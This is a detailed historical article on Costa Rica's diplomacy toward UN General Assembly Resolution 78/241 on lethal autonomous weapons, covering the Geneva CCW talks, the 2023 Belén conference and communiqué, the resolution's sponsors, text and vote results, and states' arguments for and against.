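# Costa Rica and the first UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons (Resolution 78/241)

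## The Geneva talks and the Belén conference of February 2023

On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, but it created no rules for these weapons. Costa Rica, one of the resolution's sponsors, wanted a treaty. In February 2023 it had gathered most of Latin America and the Caribbean behind that aim at a conference in Belén, near San José. The conference grew out of impatience with talks in Geneva that had run for nine years without producing a treaty.

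### What the weapons are

A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This wording follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, and the ICRC's *Una oportunidad única para prevenir el desarrollo de armas autónomas inaceptables* (2026) still uses the same core definition. A person picks the target of a remotely piloted drone, whereas an autonomous weapon scans its surroundings with sensors and uses software to compare what they detect with a "target profile", which may be as crude as a weight or a heat signature. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when.

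States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarises governments' replies to the Secretary-General. Several argued against the word "lethal", since lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and force that does not kill can also break the law. Others thought the word important. Several wanted to exclude certain anti-aircraft and missile defence systems, which have operated for decades on deterministic algorithms. Governments also disagreed on whether an autonomous weapon has to contain artificial intelligence. The argument has lasted partly because, under a wide definition, a future treaty would cover weapons that armies already own.

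Whether anyone has yet used such a weapon in war also depends on the definition. At the time of the Belén conference, the UN had documented one case, the use of Turkish drones with a fairly high degree of autonomy in Libya in 2020, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*. By August 2026 the ICRC was writing that autonomous weapons exist and are spreading fast. Yet PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, which covered a joint appeal by the two organisations that year, noted that neither had confirmed the weapons' use on the battlefield.

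### How one state can stop a treaty in Geneva

The main forum for debate on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them in 2016 (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2023). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that this was still the parties' last substantive agreement in early 2023.

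The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this forum would be a new protocol, which would require several such decisions. The experts, who work within a mandate from the parties, would normally first have to agree on a report recommending negotiations. The parties would then have to adopt a negotiating mandate and, at the end of the negotiations, the text itself. A single party can block the process at any of these points. It also has little reason to hurry, because it faces no new restrictions until there is an agreement.

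In July 2022 Costa Rica and twelve other states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, submitted a draft Protocol VI to the expert group. Under the consensus rule, a majority could not advance it. The thirteen submitted a revised draft in May 2023 and more states joined them, but it remained a proposal. Docherty and Wareham name Russia as the most notable of a handful of military powers that had blocked moves towards negotiation since 2021, and they count India and the United States among those resisting a new treaty. Russia could also use the consensus rule on procedure. Varella (2023) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, a bulletin of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that Russia prevented substantial discussion at the expert group's first session of 2022 by insisting on an informal format.

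The rule has defenders, including some in Latin America. Argentina, a co-author of the draft protocol, told the Secretary-General in 2024 that the CCW was the appropriate forum, partly because the states with the most advanced technology in the field belong to it. A treaty without those states would mainly bind countries that were never going to build the weapons.

A further difficulty was that a number of Caribbean states had not joined the CCW. Only states that have joined take part in its decisions, so these states had no say in whether negotiations opened, however the larger powers behaved. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), a comment by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, counts bringing these states into the conversation among the merits of the Belén conference.

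### The joint statement of October 2022

Before the Belén conference, a larger and looser coalition had formed in New York. On 21 October 2022, in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) by 70 states declared an "urgent need" for rules and measures on autonomy in weapons. The 70 included Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico, as well as the United States, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea. Russia, China, India, Brazil and Cuba did not join.

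A group that wide could agree only on terms open to interpretation. The measures it had in mind were "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", and it wanted people to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" over weapons, wording that even governments opposed to any single standard of human control could accept. It recorded growing agreement on both prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest. But the signatories referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" and never mentioned a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) overstated what they had signed when it reported that more than seventy states had backed binding rules.

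The seventy states also welcomed two conferences that their hosts had already announced, a Dutch one on the responsible military use of AI and a Costa Rican regional one on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons.

### Who came to Belén, and why Costa Rica invited them

The government of Costa Rica organised the conference of 23 and 24 February 2023 with FUNPADEM, a Costa Rican foundation for peace and democracy. In 2021 FUNPADEM and the ministries of foreign affairs, public security, and science had already launched a national campaign "for a country free of autonomous weapons".

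Officials connected this policy with the country's lack of an army. The conference announcement, carried in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), presents the invitation as in keeping with the country's status as an "unarmed democracy", its neutrality and its record of leading peace efforts. It also links the invitation to the region's status as a nuclear-weapon-free zone and to reports that armed forces were buying and using increasingly autonomous weapons.

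In the days before the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition campaigning for a treaty, held its own meeting in Costa Rica. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, the vice minister for multilateral affairs, spoke at the closing session. "We want to move forward with this important issue and right now," he said, as Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* reports. "We cannot wait any longer." The meeting's theme was "digital dehumanization", the reduction of people to data points, and Costa Rica made a similar argument in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes the submission, which called it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to such weapons because this "reduces human beings to mere data". Costa Rica added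 that existing law "does not have all the answers" and that biased systems could reproduce old discrimination against vulnerable groups. Costa Rica (2026) later told the UN Disarmament Commission, in a passage on new military technologies, that every capability deployed without a legal framework leaves less room to negotiate one.

Twenty-nine Latin American and Caribbean states took part, including Brazil, Mexico, Saint Lucia and Suriname, according to *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a New Zealand campaign's notice on Scoop. Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers, including Russia, the United States, Austria, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

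### What the speakers argued

The speakers whose arguments are on record mostly shared the hosts' aims. In a video address to the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, pointed to nine years of failed attempts at a regulatory framework and said rules would keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of force.

In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger (2023), called for prohibitions on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people directly, with strict constraints on all others. To encourage the delegates, she said that Latin American and Caribbean states had played an essential part in the treaties on nuclear weapons and the arms trade, and had helped to stop weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions.

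Docherty made the fullest case, in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. Part of it concerns what machines can do. A weapon may fail to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier because it misses cues such as tone of voice. It may also be unable to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, a judgement the law leaves to a reasonable commander. This part depends on the state of the technology, and even the 70 states of October 2022 had accepted that new technologies could sometimes help protect civilians better.

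Her other arguments would hold even if the machines became very good. She argued that a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, so letting it choose whom to kill strips that person of dignity. Someone could also deliberately build discrimination into a target profile, for instance by using skin colour, or by treating beards as a sign of young men of military age. Holding an operator criminally responsible for a weapon whose actions they could neither predict nor control is legally difficult and arguably unfair. Suing the manufacturer is also hard, which leaves victims without a remedy. She expected the same problems in policing, where officers may use force only as a last resort and can often talk a person down.

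Docherty wanted the treaty to ban weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control", and to require such control over all others. By this she meant a combination of an operator who understands how the system works, technology that behaves predictably, and limits on the time and area in which it operates.

She told the delegates to leave the CCW. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the UN, and the General Assembly started the process that produced the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. She said that committed states could produce a strong treaty by such routes in fifteen months or less. She answered the worry about absent military powers by arguing that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, and that the stigma influences states that never join and even armed groups. This is the weakest part of the argument for leaving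 Geneva, because she cited only "experience" in general and no particular case.

### The Belén Communiqué

The conference ended with a joint statement, the Belén Communiqué. In its preamble, the states say that meaningful human control is "paramount" in order "to prevent further dehumanization of warfare" and to keep individuals accountable and states responsible. They invoke the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They also write of "developing and strengthening" the international legal framework, which implies they think existing law is inadequate.

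Four commitments follow, as summarised in The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*:

1. to collaborate in promoting "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems;
2. to take an active part in advancing common positions for that negotiation;
3. to strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia;
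4. to go on talking among themselves, with a view to recommendations they could promote in the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

In diplomacy, a "legally binding instrument" is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. The first commitment is firm about the goal, but it sets no deadline for opening negotiations and does not specify which weapons the states would prohibit. *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), from the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), took the word "prohibitions" to suggest that the region wanted a ban on systems that target people. That reading matches what the ICRC and the campaigners had asked for, but the commitment itself does not go that far.

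The fourth commitment allows for work both in the CCW and in other forums. Some delegations, including those of Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, welcomed possible action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Argentina, as its later reply shows, still considered the CCW the right forum, and Costa Rica had referred in its invitation to contributing to the Geneva talks as well as to other forums. The states had agreed only that they might work elsewhere, so Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) went slightly beyond the text in welcoming a "decision to work in alternative forums".

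The exact number of states that endorsed the communiqué is uncertain. News reports, campaigners and, later in 2023, the president of the ICRC gave the figure as 33. But that is also the total number of states in Latin America and the Caribbean, all of them members of OPANAL (2024), the agency for the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Four of those states (Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis) are missing from the list of participants, and Docherty and Wareham wrote of "nearly every country" and "over 30 States". None of these accounts lists the endorsers. A state can endorse a text without sending a delegation, and Nicaragua later joined an Ibero-American reply to the Secretary-General that repeated the four commitments. The safer figure is "more than thirty", which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023).

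### The texts from The Hague and Washington

Two other texts appeared on 16 February, a week before the Belén conference. One was the "call to action" issued at the close of the summit in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. The Dutch government listed 57 countries as endorsing it. The other was a draft political declaration from the United States, a set of best practices for the military use of AI that the State Department described as not legally binding.

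The Hague text and the US declaration both covered military AI in general, a far wider field than weapons that select their own targets, and they asked for much less on those weapons. They accepted that states would go on developing autonomous weapons as long as they complied with existing law and ethical principles. Neither text calls for new law. The Hague text even warns that a state that adopts AI too late may find itself at a military disadvantage, as well as warning that premature use could do harm. Varella noticed that the US delegation proposed prohibitions as one of four themes for discussion in an online consultation of the Geneva expert group on 20 February, even though the US declaration of four days earlier does not recognise that any autonomous weapon should be prohibited.

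Docherty and Wareham judged the Belén text "significantly stronger" than the other two, and its demand for law plainly was stronger. Its endorsers, however, had less to give up. Docherty and Wareham list ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, including China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States, and none of the ten is in Latin America or the Caribbean. To reach those governments, Costa Rica needed a forum where all of them were members and none had a veto. In September 2023 Costa Rica's foreign minister, citing the communiqué, announced a General Assembly resolution with Austria and Mexico.

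## How Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico brought the draft to the General Assembly

Ten days after the Belén conference, the Group of Governmental Experts returned to Geneva. It met from 6 to 10 March 2023 and from 15 to 19 May, and adopted its report on the last day, as the UN General Assembly noted that autumn. Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico took part, according to a draft of the report by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023). By May the delegations were considering two very different texts. The United States and six allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, had submitted draft articles in March to clarify how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, while Costa Rica and its partners wanted a new protocol. The US delegation later counted more than fifteen proposals in two years, as the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records, but none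 led to negotiations on a treaty.

### The Caribbean conference in Port of Spain

The Caribbean states outside the CCW had no vote in Geneva, but were working out their own position. At a workshop in Port of Spain in July, Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, urged members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) not to hesitate in preparing for these weapons, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* (2023).

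A full conference followed in the same city on 5 and 6 September. CARICOM's crime and security agency organised it with the attorney general's office, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde, spoke at the opening. CARICOM (2023) reports that she and the other officials who addressed the conference all wanted a new treaty.

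The conference adopted a declaration that is more specific than the Belén Communiqué, which did not specify the weapons a treaty should ban. In Port of Spain the states committed themselves to work for a ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that use force without meaningful human control, and on weapons designed or used to apply force against people, with regulations for other autonomous weapons. Caribbean governments also feared that the weapons would reach gangs and other criminals, a concern that had received little attention in the Geneva talks, which deal mostly with war. They wanted a treaty to take account of policing and border security.

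The declaration also encouraged "engagement on AWS matters within the UN General Assembly", a more direct call to take the issue to the Assembly than anything in the Belén commitments. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes that passage and ends with a call for states to co-sponsor and vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign published this before the Assembly's high-level week in late September, so a resolution was already in preparation when Costa Rica's foreign minister announced one.

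### What André announced

Arnoldo André mentioned the resolution in only one sentence of a speech that also covered Ukraine, migration, development finance and the oceans. Costa Rica's foreign ministry published the speech, *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General* (André, 2023), on 23 September. André said that the militarisation of new technologies raised specific problems, so Costa Rica would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, "conforme a lo acordado" (in accordance with what was agreed) in the Belén Communiqué.

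Taken literally, this would mean that the Latin American and Caribbean states had agreed in February to bring a resolution to the General Assembly. In The Costa Rica News's summary, none of the communiqué's four commitments mentions a resolution. The closest is a promise to develop recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums", which include the General Assembly. More plausibly, André presented the resolution as one way of carrying out the communiqué. Austria had attended the Belén conference only as an observer and had no part in the regional agreement.

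The rest of the speech helps to explain why the General Assembly appealed to Costa Rica. André called the Security Council paralysed and "dysfunctional", welcomed the Assembly's more active role in peace and security, and said Costa Rica was at the forefront of this trend. "Our only weapon must be international law," he said in Spanish. He did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons or say what the resolution would request.

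### The appeal for a treaty by 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking states to go much further than a resolution. In July 2023, in a set of policy proposals called the New Agenda for Peace, he had called on them to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In the first week of October, he and ICRC president Spoljaric Egger jointly appealed to states to "establish new international rules on autonomous weapons systems" and again called for a treaty by 2026.

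Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023) reports that delegates took up the appeal when the First Committee met the following week. The Holy See welcomed the 2026 target. The ICRC said it was hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such a weapon against a person would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law of war. Costa Rica called for human control, arguing that the weapons follow algorithms and cannot act "with a sense of human morality or human dignity". Kiribati, which is not a party to the CCW, wanted bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. That week, Austria submitted a draft that contained neither a ban nor a target date.

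### The sponsors

Austria submitted the draft, numbered A/C.1/78/L.56, on 11 October. According to the UN General Assembly's report on the committee's work, it did so on behalf of itself and 26 other states, including Costa Rica and Mexico. Sixteen more states joined later, bringing the total to 43 sponsors. Human Rights Watch (2024) also counts Austria and 42 co-sponsors.

Eleven of the 43 are in Latin America and the Caribbean:

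- Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, and Trinidad and Tobago sponsored the draft from the start.
- Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Honduras joined later.

All eleven sponsors from the region had sent delegations to Belén, but they make up a third of its states. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Argentina did not sponsor the resolution, although Argentina had written the draft protocol with Costa Rica. A state can support a text without sponsoring it, so their absence is not evidence of opposition, but it does make it less likely that the whole region had settled on this resolution in February. More than half of the sponsors were European, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the draft.

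### What "core group" rests on

Diplomats use "core group" for the few states that develop a draft and seek support for it. This is not a formal status under UN rules, so any claim that Costa Rica belonged to a core group needs evidence of what it did. André's sentence is the best evidence that Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico formed the core group for this resolution.

Other accounts agree that Costa Rica was involved early but do not single it out. Before the draft reached the committee, Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023) reported that Austria would table it and that ten states had already agreed to co-sponsor it: Belgium, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. The campaign's later article, *164 states vote against the machine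 at the UN General Assembly* (2023), credits the text to "a cross-regional group of states" and to consultations in Geneva and New York, but does not name the group's members.

UN documents give the leading role to Austria alone. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) lists Austria as the only "Main Sponsor" of L.56. Other drafts on the list have more than one, with Kazakhstan and Kiribati sharing the entry for a draft on the legacy of nuclear weapons, and Mexico, Australia and New Zealand sharing another for a draft on the nuclear test ban. But the list is administrative and does not show who wrote a text or who persuaded other governments to back it.

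There is no record of how the three governments divided the drafting and negotiating, even in the committee speeches. General statements on drafts about conventional weapons were due to end on 31 October, the day before the vote. For L.56, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) lists one general statement, by Austria, and nothing from Costa Rica or Mexico, although both countries explained their votes on several other drafts. The evidence supports saying that Austria led and that Costa Rica was an early partner, but not that Costa Rica was the author of the resolution or of any particular paragraph.

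### What the resolution contains

The United Nations text is barely two pages long. The Assembly gives its reasons in nine preambular paragraphs and states its requests and decisions in four operative paragraphs.

The Assembly affirms in the first preambular paragraph that international law, including the UN Charter, the law of war and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. Governments that think existing law is enough can accept this as readily as those that want more law. The second paragraph covers the promise of new technologies, which could help protect civilians better "in certain circumstances". The third covers the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns that military uses of AI and autonomy raise.

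In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups and other non-state actors. The Caribbean states had stressed this last danger in Port of Spain, though there is no evidence that it was included because of them.

In the fifth paragraph the Assembly welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Group of Governmental Experts and underlines its "significant progress". This praise is generous, given how impatient sponsors such as Costa Rica were with the Group's talks in Geneva. The sixth paragraph notes a resolution on what new military technologies mean for human rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted by consensus in October 2022.

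The seventh paragraph acknowledges the "important contribution" of four meetings held in 2023: the summit in The Hague, the conference in Costa Rica, one in Luxembourg in April, and the one in Trinidad and Tobago. It gives the date of Costa Rica's conference but does not mention the Belén Communiqué. A government could vote for the paragraph without endorsing the conference's conclusions, particularly since the same list includes the summit in The Hague, which had ended with no call for new law. Some states still objected to the paragraph, and the committee voted on it separately.

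The eighth paragraph recognises the contributions of UN bodies, the ICRC, campaigners, academics and industry. The ninth recognises the Secretary-General's efforts on autonomous weapons in the New Agenda for Peace, but does not mention the treaty he called for there or its 2026 deadline.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly said that governments urgently needed to deal with the problems these weapons pose, "in particular through" the CCW's expert group in Geneva. It thus took up the subject while keeping the CCW as the main forum.

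The second contains the main request, which is for the Secretary-General to ask member and observer states for their views on how to address those concerns and on "the role of humans in the use of force". He must then submit a report, with the replies in an annex, to the Assembly's next session, which would open in September 2024. The request goes to every UN member, including those that never joined the CCW, and to the two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine.

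The draft requires a "substantive report reflecting the full range of views received", so the objections of states opposed to any treaty would have to appear beside the proposals of states that want one. Before and after Austria submitted the draft, campaigners described this as a report "on the way forward", which suggests recommendations and is more ambitious than the text.

The third operative paragraph also requires the Secretary-General to invite views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to include them in the annex. The fourth places "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session. This mattered a good deal to the campaign because it gave governments a fixed occasion to discuss the report and propose something further. Without it, the subject might have gone back to Geneva after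 the Secretary-General delivered his report.

### Why the sponsors did not ask for a treaty

The Belén states had wanted "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument, a term that does not occur in the resolution. The word "prohibitions" appears only in the full title of the CCW. The communiqué had called meaningful human control paramount, but the resolution instead lists the "role of humans" as a topic on which governments may comment. The resolution is weaker even than the joint statement of October 2022, because the signatories of that statement saw an urgent need for rules, while the resolution mentions only an urgent need to "address" concerns.

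No statement on record by Costa Rica, Austria or Mexico explains why the resolution asks for so little. Austria's ambassador, Schweitzer, came closest at a first consultation in Geneva on 20 September, when he explained why Austria wanted a resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots, he said that technology was advancing faster than the international discussions and that the resolution would give them new impetus.

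The sponsors kept the wording modest even though no state could have vetoed a bolder draft in the General Assembly. By late September, Stop Killer Robots counted 100 states in favour of negotiating new law, so a bolder draft would have started with many supporters.

A draft calling for negotiations would probably have lost other supporters. The resolution won 152 votes in December, so around fifty of the states that voted for it were not on the campaign's count of treaty supporters that September. The United States is the clearest example. According to the UN General Assembly's record, its delegate told the First Committee on 1 November that the time was not right to begin negotiating a treaty and that Washington would not support a process parallel to the one in Geneva. She still backed the draft because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the expert group's work. She probably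 could not have done so if the sponsors had asked for negotiations or left out the words about the group in Geneva.

The sponsors may also have needed modest wording to agree among themselves. They included the Netherlands, which hosted the summit in The Hague, as well as Costa Rica and Kiribati, which wanted new prohibitions. Both explanations are inferences from how governments behaved, and both fit the assessment of Stop Killer Robots, which had campaigned for the draft. The group acknowledged that the resolution "does not go far enough to call for negotiations", but valued it as a way to build confidence and bring the subject before every UN member.

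## The votes of November and December 2023 and the opponents' reasons

The First Committee approved Draft L.56 on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia again voted against it. Niger abstained this time, as did Madagascar, South Sudan and the eight states that had abstained in November.

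In every year since 2017, the Assembly has put most disarmament texts to a vote, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Two other resolutions that were new in 2023 had similar results in the committee. One on radiological weapons passed by 159 to 5 with 13 abstentions, and one on the legacy of nuclear weapons passed by 171 to 4 with 6 abstentions.

### Why the yes vote fell from 164 to 152

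The drop of twelve looks like a loss of support, but most of it was absence. A comparison of the November roll call, printed by the UN General Assembly, with the December one from the United Nations gives these changes:

- Thirteen states that had voted yes cast no vote in December: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste.
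- Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention.
- The Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, voted yes. The Gambia had told the Secretariat after the committee vote that it had meant to support the draft.

The date probably explains the absences. The Assembly dealt with most of the committee's work on 4 December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*. Draft L.56 was one of six texts whose costs the Fifth Committee, which handles UN finances, had to examine. The Assembly took these up later, on the afternoon of the Friday before Christmas, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2023). All five resolutions in that group received fewer yes votes than they had in the committee, and nine to eleven fewer states voted on each. Most of the texts that went to a vote on 4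 December had gained yes votes, according to the United Nations list of results.

Five of the draft's sponsors (Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone) did not vote on 22 December, but their sponsorship suggests that they did not oppose it. Antigua and Barbuda and Fiji had not voted in November either. In December, 27 of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean voted yes, and the other six (Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Venezuela) did not vote.

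Only three states changed a vote they had cast in November, and none of them had spoken about the draft then. Niger's change may mean little, since it had abstained on all eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately and then voted against the draft as a whole.

### The eleven paragraph votes

A delegation can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph of a draft, and a paragraph that loses is removed. The procedure also lets a government support a text while recording which parts it dislikes. On 1 November the chair announced that delegations, which he did not name, had requested votes on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs. Nobody asked for a vote on the other two, on the promise of new technologies and the value of the Geneva talks.

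The committee kept all eleven paragraphs, and so did the Assembly when it voted on them again in December. The results below are listed as yes, no and abstaining.

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 |
| Preambular 3 | Challenges and concerns | 151–0–11 | 139–0–12 |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race and stability | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 |
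| Preambular 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 |
| Preambular 7 | Conferences held in 2023 | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 |
| Preambular 8 | Contributions of outside bodies | 152–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
| Preambular 9 | Secretary-General's efforts | 152–0–13 | 138–0–14 |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address concerns | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
| Operative 2 | Request for a report | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 |
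| Operative 3 | Views from outside governments | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 |
| Operative 4 | Place on the next agenda | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 |

There are fewer yes votes in the committee column than the 164 for the whole draft largely because eleven supporters, including Armenia, Palau and Zimbabwe, voted only on the draft as a whole.

No state voted against the resolution's main request, which was for a report. Russia, Belarus and Mali abstained on it, but they voted against inviting views from civil society, scientists and industry, and against putting the subject on the next session's agenda. They seem to have minded a single report less than having more contributors and further discussion in the Assembly.

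Belarus and Mali gave no reasons for opposing the draft. Both voted as Russia did on all eleven paragraphs, which is the closest thing to an explanation. The United Arab Emirates also gave no reasons, and its votes are harder to interpret because it supported all four operative paragraphs but abstained on the draft as a whole.

India alone voted against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Its delegate did not explain that vote, but India may accept that the law applies and have objected instead to the paragraph's reference to human rights law or its omission of the word "lethal". India complained about the omission and also voted against the paragraph on the Human Rights Council. Russia, Israel and Turkey abstained on the international law paragraph, although all three told the committee that the law of war applies to these weapons.

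The paragraph acknowledging Costa Rica's conference received the fewest yes votes of the eleven, though only by one. Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia opposed it, and eleven states abstained. Cuba and Nicaragua were the only Latin American and Caribbean states to abstain, and both then voted for the whole draft. Neither explained its abstention. The paragraph also covers three other meetings, including the summit in The Hague, so the vote does not show what either government thought of the Belén conference.

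### Whether the subject belonged only in Geneva

Seventeen delegations explained their votes on the draft: two opponents (Russia and India), four abstainers (China, Iran, Israel and Turkey) and eleven supporters. Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico could not, because the Assembly's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts (United Nations, 2023). Answers to the opponents therefore have to come from other supporters, campaigners and the text of the draft.

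Russia's delegate, Belousov, called the Group of Governmental Experts "the only and best forum" for the subject. He pointed out that all the states most active in research and practical work on these weapons take part in it, and he thought it struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence. He accused the sponsors of trying to move the subject to the UN. His argument for keeping it in the Group is serious, because rules that the states building the weapons have accepted are more likely to change what those states do, and a second forum could give governments a reason to stop compromising in the first. China, India and Israel also feared that the resolution would damage the Geneva talks or duplicate their work. Turkey acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the CCW, but still saw a risk of "a parallel and competing process".

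The text protects the Geneva group more than Belousov acknowledged, since it names the group as the main place for addressing the concerns. Several supporters added that the Assembly could hear from states not heard in Geneva. Argentina valued the views of governments that do not usually take part in CCW discussions, and Indonesia made a similar point about states outside the convention. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, hoped the group would benefit from "fresher views". But its delegate said that observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations already took an active part in the group. Outsiders could therefore speak in Geneva, and their main disadvantage was that they had no say in decisions.

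The consensus rule in Geneva also let a few states block negotiations. Egypt's delegate told the committee that some states resisted new rules because they believed they could keep "an absolute dominance" in the technology. Brazil described the split in milder terms, saying that governments that hope to develop the weapons want to understand what they can do before accepting restrictions.

Russia's conduct also weakens its objection. It had stalled the expert group's first session of 2022 in a dispute over the format. At the meeting where he opposed Draft L.56, Belousov also introduced a Russian draft on information security that asked the Secretary-General to report on all states' views about how to negotiate on that subject. He called the suggestion that this would undermine the existing UN working group on the subject "simply untenable". The comparison is imperfect because that working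 group, unlike the Geneva group, belonged to the Assembly, but Russia evidently did not believe that asking every government for its views necessarily harms an existing forum.

Early events did not bear out the fear of damage to the Geneva talks either. On 17 November, sixteen days after the committee vote, the CCW's parties agreed to meet for up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). They were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. Any party could have blocked this agreement by objecting, and none did. There is no evidence that the vote in New York led to the agreement, but the vote plainly had not driven the opponents out of the talks.

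### Existing law and the claim that machines make fewer mistakes

Russia also argued that international law "fully applies" to these weapons and needs no adaptation. Israel called the law of war a sufficient framework, and Turkey noted that the Geneva Conventions already prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The rules that protect civilians cover every weapon, including weapons invented after they were written. If an autonomous weapon cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, using it is already illegal, and a new treaty might only repeat that.

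This is a weak reason to reject Draft L.56, because the draft affirms existing law and requests no new law. It is more relevant to the treaty that Costa Rica wanted. But even the United States and Australia, which opposed opening treaty talks, told the committee that states had to clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons before they could negotiate a treaty. Docherty had also argued at Belén that existing law could leave nobody accountable.

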